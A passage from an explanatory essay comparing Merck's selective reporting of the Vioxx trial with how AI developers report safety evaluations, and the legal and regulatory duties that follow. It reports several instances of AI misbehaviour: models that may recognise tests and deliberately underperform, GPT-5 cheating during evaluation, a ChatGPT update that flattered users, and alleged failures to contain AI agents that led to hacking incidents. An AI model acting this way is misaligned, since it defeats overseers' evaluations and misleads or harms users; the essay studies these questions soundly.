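In the civil part of its case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Merck's representatives had made "inaccurate, unsupported, or misleading statements" about Vioxx's heart safety to increase sales, and that federal health programmes had paid for the drug as a result. It also alleged that Merck had made false statements about heart safety to state Medicaid agencies, which insure people on low incomes, and that the agencies had relied on those statements when deciding whether to pay for the drug. Merck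 settled these allegations, so no court ruled on them.

The Oregon Department of Justice (2011) said that 43 states had joined the agreement, including Oregon, whose share was just over $1.6 million. Its announcement said the deal resolved "civil and criminal allegations" that Merck had illegally promoted Vioxx and misrepresented its safety. Merck had not pleaded guilty to misrepresenting the heart risk, though a reader of the announcement could easily conclude that it had.

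Merck also signed a corporate integrity agreement that required its senior officials to certify each year that the company was complying with the rules, and required the company to publish information about its payments to doctors. These terms applied to Merck's other drugs, since Vioxx had been off the market for seven years.

### Registering trials and posting results

Congress had meanwhile changed what companies must publish. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs, apart from the earliest and smallest. The organization running a trial has to register it in a public database within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and state which outcomes it plans to measure. It generally has to post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The results must include a table of serious adverse events, with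 the number of people affected in each group. Since 2017 the organization has also had to post the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan.

Public registration of the trial's plan and results would have corrected the most obvious omission in the VIGOR paper, because anyone could have looked up how many people on each drug had a heart attack. The registered plan would also have shown that the original design did not include a separate analysis of heart events.

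The law would have helped less with the three late heart attacks, because a company still states the period over which it counted adverse events. It might not have produced the figures quickly either, because a company seeking approval for a new use can delay posting for up to two years, and VIGOR tested Vioxx in people with rheumatoid arthritis, then an unapproved use. The law also does not cover journal articles, so Merck could have posted a complete table and still published a paper that divided the naproxen rate by the Vioxx rate and credited naproxen with the difference.

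Many organizations have not complied. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had posted results on time for 41% and either on time or late for 64%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for missing results, but the government had not imposed any by the time of the study.

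## How AI developers report safety evaluations

Merck designed VIGOR, helped run it and chose how to explain the result to doctors. AI developers usually have at least as much control over tests of their own models. A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping someone make a weapon or deceiving its users. Developers report the results mainly in system cards (sometimes called model cards), which they publish with new models.

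### From the test to the system card

To test whether a new model could help criminals break into computer networks, a developer's staff write or collect practice break-ins and choose a version of the model to test. That version may be unfinished, because training can continue until shortly before release. The staff also decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. They can give the model better instructions, more tools or more attempts, or remove the training that makes it refuse. They set a date for testing to end and a threshold score at which the model would need stronger safeguards. Then someone decides which results go into the system card, and in how much detail.

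The developer's effort can change the result a great deal. If a model completes a break-in in 10% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a threshold of 50%, the model passes if the developer reports the rate for single attempts and fails if it reports the rate for ten. The developer could truthfully print either figure, much as the VIGOR paper could divide either drug's heart attack rate by the other's. Developers work hard to get high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a low score is more convenient on tests of dangerous abilities, so readers need to know whether the developer tried as hard on those tests.

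Developers may also test a different version of a model from the one they release. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a high rank on a public leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Meta disclosed in small print that it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it did not release. The released version later ranked far lower. The leaderboard measures popularity rather than safety, but the same substitution in a safety test would be harder to notice because fewer outsiders could repeat the test.

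Some developers bring in outside testers, who still depend on the developer for much of their evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from Anthropic. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. VIGOR's outside authors had also worked from incomplete data, but METR told readers where its evidence came from.

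### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that claim to investors the same day.

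METR had access to a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), compares the private and public versions and reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private one was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

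METR published its criticism on 5 November. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quoted METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR still agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

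The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because of that threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended share-offering filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

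The difference between Anthropic's private and public wording resembles Merck's conduct in March 2000, when Merck gave the FDA two explanations for the VIGOR results and the public only one. In both cases a company described its uncertainty to a specialist reader and published something firmer. But Merck didn't tell the public that its drug might be causing heart attacks, while Anthropic told the public that its research had accelerated and was imprecise about how much. Anthropic had also invited the reviewer who criticized it, and the criticism came less than three months after the report, whereas the FDA's warning letter to Merck came almost eighteen months after the VIGOR press release.

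Commercial motives are also harder to identify in Anthropic's case than in Merck's. Merck expected a stronger heart warning to halve Vioxx sales. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors might have liked to hear that its research was moving twice as fast. But the same figure would have alarmed people who worry about self-improving AI and brought the company closer to its own threshold.

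### Redactions and Anthropic's response

The same day, METR published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers progress up to October. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing Anthropic researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Because this estimate covers later months than the August report, it cannot show by itself that the August wording was wrong. The private version of the August report is better evidence of that.

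Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, tell readers that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

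Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". She did not address the criticism of the August wording.

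The redactions are a serious limitation, but METR's readers know that they are seeing only part of the evidence, whereas the journal's readers had no way of knowing that the VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks. It is also unclear whether the redacted evidence strengthens or weakens the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

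Anthropic does not always use this power. It could have vetoed publication of an October review of another part of the August report, which covered misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

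### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and made the model available for free within days. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety. She said the company regarded the release as "experimental" and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

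Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, and outside experts criticized it for giving little detail about dangerous abilities. Google later published fuller results, which showed that the model had reached an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking a public pledge on safety. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

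Google's fault was timing. It did not present a bad result as a good one, and it did publish the warning, but people used the model for weeks before they could read about the tests. Google justified the delay by calling the model "experimental", but that label had little to do with how many people could use it. That April, OpenAI similarly released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Developers can reasonably report less about weaker models, but in both cases the developer also decided which label applied.

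### VIGOR's choices in AI reports

Estimates of AI progress depend as heavily on the choice of comparison as VIGOR's heart attack result did. METR measured Anthropic's progress with a score that combines many benchmarks. The figures below come from Brinsa and from a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Measure of Anthropic's speed-up | Estimate |
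|---|---|
| Benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with Anthropic's earlier models | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic staff on their own work, in informal polls | About 12 times |

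A developer could publish only the 1.4 to seem slow or only the 1.9 to seem fast. METR published both and suggested that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models to compare, so it understates how uncertain the result is.

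Anthropic's August report had a cut-off date of 15 July, a month before publication (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In VIGOR, Merck stopped counting heart events four weeks before it stopped counting stomach events. Anthropic had an ordinary reason for the gap, since its staff had to write 186 pages, and it explained the coverage dates in the report. But a month matters more for AI than for a drug, which does not change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows by about a fifth in a month, so even a report that discloses its cut-off date can be out of date when it is published.

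VIGOR had a clear primary endpoint for the stomach, and the paper gave heart attacks much less space. AI evaluators often have trouble finding an endpoint that stays useful. Once models score close to the maximum on a test, it no longer separates a capable model from a more capable one, and evaluators call it saturated. Most of Anthropic's tests of automated research were saturated by the time of its February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company therefore based its finding about the model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

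METR (2026) criticized that survey in May for its small size, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even if the 16 people surveyed had been a random sample and had all answered no, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have answered yes. METR said that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low". It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

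By August, Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research and listed the change in the introduction to its new report. A drug company that redefined a trial's endpoint between two analyses would look suspicious. Anthropic's change is easier to defend because its old measures had stopped working and it announced the new one. Even so, the change makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the risk has risen since the last report.

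The VIGOR paper also reassured doctors by citing results for a subgroup, the patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin. No documented AI case from 2025 or 2026 closely matches this. METR's estimate covers only tasks that a computer can grade, and the speed-up may be smaller on messier work. But METR stated that limit prominently and did not use its results to suggest that other tasks were safe.

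There is no close match for the naproxen hypothesis either, as no AI developer has publicly explained away a bad safety result while its scientists privately doubted the explanation. But evaluators face a similar problem when a model does badly on a dangerous task. The reassuring explanation is that the model lacks the ability, but it might have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed.

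METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was holding back during evaluation. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and judged that it was probably not holding back, though it also found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. The checklist depends on OpenAI's honesty, but reading the model's reasoning was a real test of whether it was holding back.

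### What surveys of AI reporting have found

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators on subjects including data, testing and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The indicators and the companies had both changed since 2024, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

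*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), by Anka Reuel and colleagues, reviewed 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later evaluations for their coverage of bias, privacy, environmental costs and similar subjects. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found that the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety results.

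These surveys show that developers leave out a lot, but not that they leave out the worst results. To show that, researchers would have to compare published results with unpublished ones. Psaty and Kronmal could do this with Merck's counts of deaths only because patients' lawyers had obtained the company's files.

METR's reviews come closest to that kind of comparison, and their findings are mixed. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and found the evidence "generally clearly represented" (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Two months later, it found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. All these reviews concern Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access. Its faults are therefore better documented than those of companies that allow no outside review, but that is no reason to think its reporting is worse.

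### Where the comparison with a drug trial fails

Writers who compare AI with medicines usually focus on regulatory approval. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, for example, asked what AI regulators could learn from the FDA in *Safe before Sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Few, if any, published works compare system cards with the publication of the VIGOR trial, and AI safety evaluations differ from clinical trials in important ways.

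A typical AI evaluation has no randomized groups like VIGOR's. Testers compare one model with a threshold or an earlier model. Trials that compare people who have a model's help with people who don't are rare. AI evaluators also mostly estimate harm that has not happened yet, so they have no count of missing events to add back to a table. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon may be disagreeing about which tasks matter, and more data may not settle that.

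Patients in VIGOR did not know which drug they were taking, but a model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which Anthropic listed among the limitations of its August report. But outsiders can repeat many tests on a released model for little money, whereas repeating VIGOR would have required thousands of patients. This makes misleading results about a model easier to expose, unless the model is available only inside the company.

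AI developers also volunteer bad news more readily than Merck did. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that should catch dangerous requests. Mowshowitz was impressed that Anthropic had voluntarily revealed so much alarming information, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

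OpenAI made a similar disclosure in May 2025, after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It said that some of its own testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because other tests looked good. Loud complaints from users had partly prompted the disclosure, but OpenAI made it without a subpoena.

### Selective reporting and honest uncertainty

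An estimate that runs from 1.1 to 2.9 is uncertain, and the honest way to report it is to publish the whole range. Reporting is selective when the writer omits a result or doubt they know of that would change a careful reader's view. A reader who finds a wrong or vague figure in a system card usually cannot tell whether the reporting was selective without seeing what the developer knew at the time.

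The August wording is the clearest documented AI case, because Anthropic had written in the private version that it might already have passed a factor of 2. It is also mild, since a reader who believed "not yet" would have been only slightly wrong about the speed. The miscounted survey answer looks more like carelessness, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to its review. Google temporarily withheld a relevant warning by delaying, but nothing public shows what its staff knew about the cyberattack result on the day of release.

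## What the Vioxx rulings imply for AI developers' legal duties

Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot in 1,000 simulated conversations with a suicidal user, and it gives a dangerous answer in 30 of them. The company's previous model did so in 6 of 1,000. The relative risk is 5 (confidence interval 2.1 to 12), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In its system card, the developer omits the counts, suggests that the older model was unusually cautious, and calls the new one safe.

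The example is invented, but it raises most of the questions that courts answered about VIGOR. Few courts have ruled on AI developers' duties, so many answers are inferences from the law on drugs and other products. But the basic duty is settled. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law already requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. Anyone hurt by a lack of such care can sue for negligence.

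### Whether a chatbot is a product

John McDarby sued under New Jersey's product liability statute, and nobody doubted that a Vioxx tablet was a product. Software is harder to classify. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought most courts would not treat it as a product unless it was part of a physical device. One of them, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, still called the question unsettled in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but noted that prominent appeal rulings had begun to treat apps as products.

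He also cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major injury suit over a chatbot. Megan Garcia blamed the company's chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida held that the chatbot was a product, at least where her claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling decided only whether the suit could go ahead, and the parties settled before any appeal. The law is clearer in the European Union, where a new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026.

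American plaintiffs can sue for negligence whether or not courts treat a chatbot as a product. If it is a product, they can also bring claims over defective design, some of which do not require proof of carelessness. In New Jersey, however, Thomas Cona lost his consumer fraud award because the state's product liability statute absorbs claims for harm caused by a product. If a court there called a chatbot a product, its injured users might likewise lose the chance of triple damages for consumer fraud.

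### Who needs a warning, and on what evidence

Merck mainly had to warn doctors. Most chatbot users have no expert between them and the developer, so the developer would probably have to warn them directly. A business that builds its own service on a developer's model is more like a doctor, since it can judge the risks for its customers and pass on warnings.

A system card may not adequately warn the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, and few people read such a document before asking a chatbot for advice. A developer that disclosed a danger only in such a document could say that it had hidden nothing, but a jury might still find that it had not warned the user.

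Warnings do little about deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to build a computer worm will ignore them, and the worm's victims will never see them. The victims would have to argue that the developer's safeguards were too weak or that it should not have released the model. Courts often reject such claims if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI companies would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen it, because many of them have publicly acknowledged the danger.

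Federal rules required Merck to add a warning once it had reasonable evidence of an association between Vioxx and a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug caused it. No comparable rule specifies when an AI developer must warn users. Under the general law of negligence, courts consider what a careful company would have foreseen and done.

The hypothetical test result would be strong evidence on that point, although VIGOR counted heart attacks in patients and the chatbot test counts dangerous answers to simulated users. The result is more direct evidence than Merck had before VIGOR, when its urine tests and a theory about clotting only suggested a way in which Vioxx might cause harm. The chatbot actually gave the dangerous answers. A failed crash test is a better comparison, since no one has been hurt but the manufacturer knows what the car does. A court would probably find that the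 developer knew of the risk, even if nobody could yet say how many users it would injure.

The developer would also have less excuse for delay than Merck, which spent about six months negotiating its 2002 label with the FDA. A company that runs its own chatbot can usually add a warning or change the model without asking anyone.

### What government testing or an audit would count for

Merck argued that the FDA's approval of its label should protect it. New Jersey law presumed that an approved warning was adequate, although McDarby overcame that presumption. AI developers have no approved label to which such a presumption could apply. A legislature could create a similar presumption, for instance for companies that pass an audit. Without one, courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as "necessary, but not sufficient", in the words of van der Merwe and colleagues.

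*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal weight, because courts consult them when deciding what reasonable care requires. But following common practice is not a complete defence. The paper cites a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although most tugboats lacked one. A developer therefore cannot defend a poor safety test just by showing that its rivals run the same one.

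An outside review's value in court probably depends on what the reviewer saw. Under *Albrecht*, the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on the bone drug Fosamax, a drug company can rely on the FDA's rejection of a warning only if the company fully informed the agency. By analogy, a developer that showed a government tester all 1,000 conversations and followed its advice would have good evidence of care. The tester's approval would be much weaker evidence if the developer had supplied only an average safety score.

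Full disclosure to the reviewer would not excuse misleading the public. The FDA knew about the VIGOR results while doctors were still hearing that naproxen explained the heart attacks. An audit can also hurt the company that commissioned it, because a plaintiff could use the auditor's criticism to show what the company knew.

McDarby lost his punitive damages because they depended on proof that Merck had withheld information from the FDA, and the judges held that policing such conduct was a federal matter. That reasoning should not protect a developer that deceives a state agency, since punishing the deception would not interfere with any federal agency's powers. But the state legislature may still allow only officials to enforce the law, as California has done.

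### The new transparency laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to publish or report safety information. The table lists their main terms.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties limited to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarize catastrophic-risk assessments when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
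| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

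Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two state laws but also requires a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. No other state requires one. An auditor with access to the underlying results could notice a missing count or a reversed ratio that a reader could not detect from the published summary.

SB 53 comes closest to a rule against selective reporting. It forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

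SB 53 is in one way stricter than the law Merck's shareholders relied on, because its exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. The shareholders had to show that Merck meant to deceive investors or was reckless. Under SB 53, a scientist's sincere belief in an explanation like the naproxen hypothesis would not meet the exception if a reasonable person with the same evidence would have spoken more cautiously. This is an inference from the wording, as no court has yet interpreted it.

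The rule is narrow, though, because a catastrophic risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan notes that the definition also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. A chatbot that encourages many separate users to harm themselves would fall outside the definition, so the invented developer's system card would not break SB 53's rule, however misleading it was.

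SB 53 also gives developers considerable control over how they present their results. They must summarize their assessment results, but they do not have to give the number of dangerous answers or describe every test. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Investigators could later compare the two versions, as researchers compared Merck's internal and reported death counts. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

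Europe's code of practice goes further on the quality of testing. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to try hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, so that a weak effort does not produce a reassuring score. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. A company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined €900 million for breaching the Act.

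Most of the detail goes to the AI Office, however, and the public may see only a summary. Regulators could therefore know much more about a model than its users do, as the FDA knew more about VIGOR than doctors did.

### Chat logs instead of relative risk

Ernst, Garza and Peterson lost because they could not prove that Vioxx had caused their particular injuries. Under the doubling rule, a drug is the more likely cause of an injury if its relative risk is above 2. Chatbot plaintiffs have weaker statistical evidence, with no good relative risk to cite, because nobody has run a large trial that compares suicides among people with and without a chatbot. But they often have better evidence about the individual case, because a chatbot often leaves a transcript, whereas Vioxx left no trace in the body.

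A transcript can show that a user asked a chatbot how to do something dangerous, received instructions and followed them. That may prove the chatbot's part in the injury better than a population study could, but it doesn't establish whether the user would have come to harm anyway. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, blame ChatGPT in *Raine v. OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that he already had a mental illness. Merck made the same kind of argument about patients who already had clogged arteries.

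For misuse, the closest equivalent of relative risk may come from trials that give a model's help to some people and not others. Suppose 12% of novices complete a practice cyberattack with the model and 4% complete it without. The relative risk is 3, so by the doubling formula the model accounts for two thirds of the successes in the first group. If the comparison group instead uses a rival's model and 10% succeed, the relative risk falls to 1.2 and the share to one sixth. A developer could choose the second comparison to make its model look harmless, much as Merck's choice of naproxen as the comparison drug made it possible to dispute whether Vioxx itself raised the risk.

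Neither figure helps a victim who cannot tell which model the attacker used. A company that runs its own model can record how people use it, but usually can't once it lets others download the model. Ramakrishnan points out that the difficulty of proving cause could therefore reward companies for allowing downloads, the riskier kind of release.

A claimant also has to connect the injury to what the developer did wrong. If the fault was too little testing, she must show that more testing would have revealed the problem and led the developer to prevent her injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that this may be difficult because AI models are opaque. He proposes strict liability for some harms, which means developers would have to pay for them even if they had taken reasonable care.

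Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules for proving causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Some presume, for example, that people would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court let a judge infer causation from the fact that the harm was the kind whose risk made the conduct negligent.

The Vioxx appeals give reason to be cautious about that reply. Juries seemed to make allowances for claimants after hearing damaging evidence about Merck's conduct, but the appeal judges in *Ernst*, *Garza* and *Peterson* did not. Texas is stricter than many states, so someone suing an AI developer might do better elsewhere. The new EU directive is more generous. It lets a court presume a defect or its causal role when the claimant has shown that either is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

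### What a developer tells investors

Merck's shareholders had to prove scienter. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company without proving it if the registration statement, the formal document describing the offer, contains a material falsehood or misleading omission. *Omnicare* dealt with this part of the law. The usual protection for forecasts also does not cover initial public offerings.

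In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when it already had. The same reasoning may apply to AI safety tests. In November, Anthropic revised the filing for its 2026 share offering, replacing a warning that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research with a statement that it had met the threshold.

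Anthropic limited that danger by correcting the registration statement before it took effect, since this kind of liability depends on what the statement contains at that time. The amended version also explained what the finding rested on, so a buyer who disagreed with Anthropic's judgement could hardly complain that the company had hidden the basis for it. No court has considered whether the filing is adequate.

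Securities law may be a poor remedy for understated AI risks, because shareholders can recover damages only if they lost money. Merck's shares fell when investors learned that Vioxx was dangerous. But if investors learn that a model is more capable than its developer admitted, they may expect higher profits and bid the shares up. Shareholders would then have no loss to recover, even if the news alarmed the public. They would be more likely to have a claim if the hidden risk led to a recall, a ban or many lawsuits.

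### The states' suits against OpenAI

Consumer protection laws generally let state attorneys general sue over deceptive statements without proving that anyone's shares fell or that a product injured a particular person. States used these laws to obtain $58 million from Merck in 2008, and in 2026 they turned their attention to OpenAI.

Florida sued first, on 1 June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of "concealing serious risks, suppressing internal safety warnings" and deceiving the public. The complaint has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and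 Sam Altman* explains that Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. While the case is pending, the order would bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). This would go much further than requiring OpenAI to correct an advertisement.

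Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence or suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing models too quickly with too little testing, and they rely partly on whistleblowers. California sued in November over deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

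Arizona's complaint shows how broadly states can use the idea of deception. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sorts its claims into five groups:

1. false statements about safety, human oversight and suitability for teenagers;
2. failure to disclose design features, such as flattery, that make users dependent;
3. an inherently dangerous and addictive product without adequate age checks or testing;
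4. unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
5. failure to contain AI agents during tests, and concealment of the resulting hacking incidents.

The first and last are closest to the Vioxx disputes. If OpenAI's internal evaluations contradicted its public claims, the states could use them much as patients' lawyers used Merck's emails. For now the suits rely on the same limited set of known evidence, mostly chat logs and whistleblower accounts. Harm to users does not by itself show that OpenAI knew its statements were misleading, though some consumer protection laws do not require knowledge. The states may learn more if the cases reach discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents.

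OpenAI denies that it is indifferent to safety. It told reporters that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that the company also pointed to parental controls, break reminders and outside experts who review its models' behaviour. Many of the allegations may predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, although the states doubt that the current version is any safer. In court OpenAI could also argue that "safe" is too general to be false, but that argument is weaker when a claim about testing is more specific.

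The possible penalties are much larger than those in the transparency laws. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 users as a violation, the total would be $1 billion, though it might count far fewer. The allegations remain unproven, and the October and November suits were only weeks old at the start of December.

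### Meta's internal research

The states are following an approach that has worked against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, after seeing Meta's internal research and warnings from its staff. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal. The case is probably the closest recent parallel to the claims about Merck's marketing, because the state did not have to prove what had caused any individual child's injury.

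In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The settlement ended another trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. The sum shows how seriously a company may take such claims, but like the Vioxx settlement, the Meta settlement does not establish which of the company's statements were deceptive.

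### The argument that liability discourages testing

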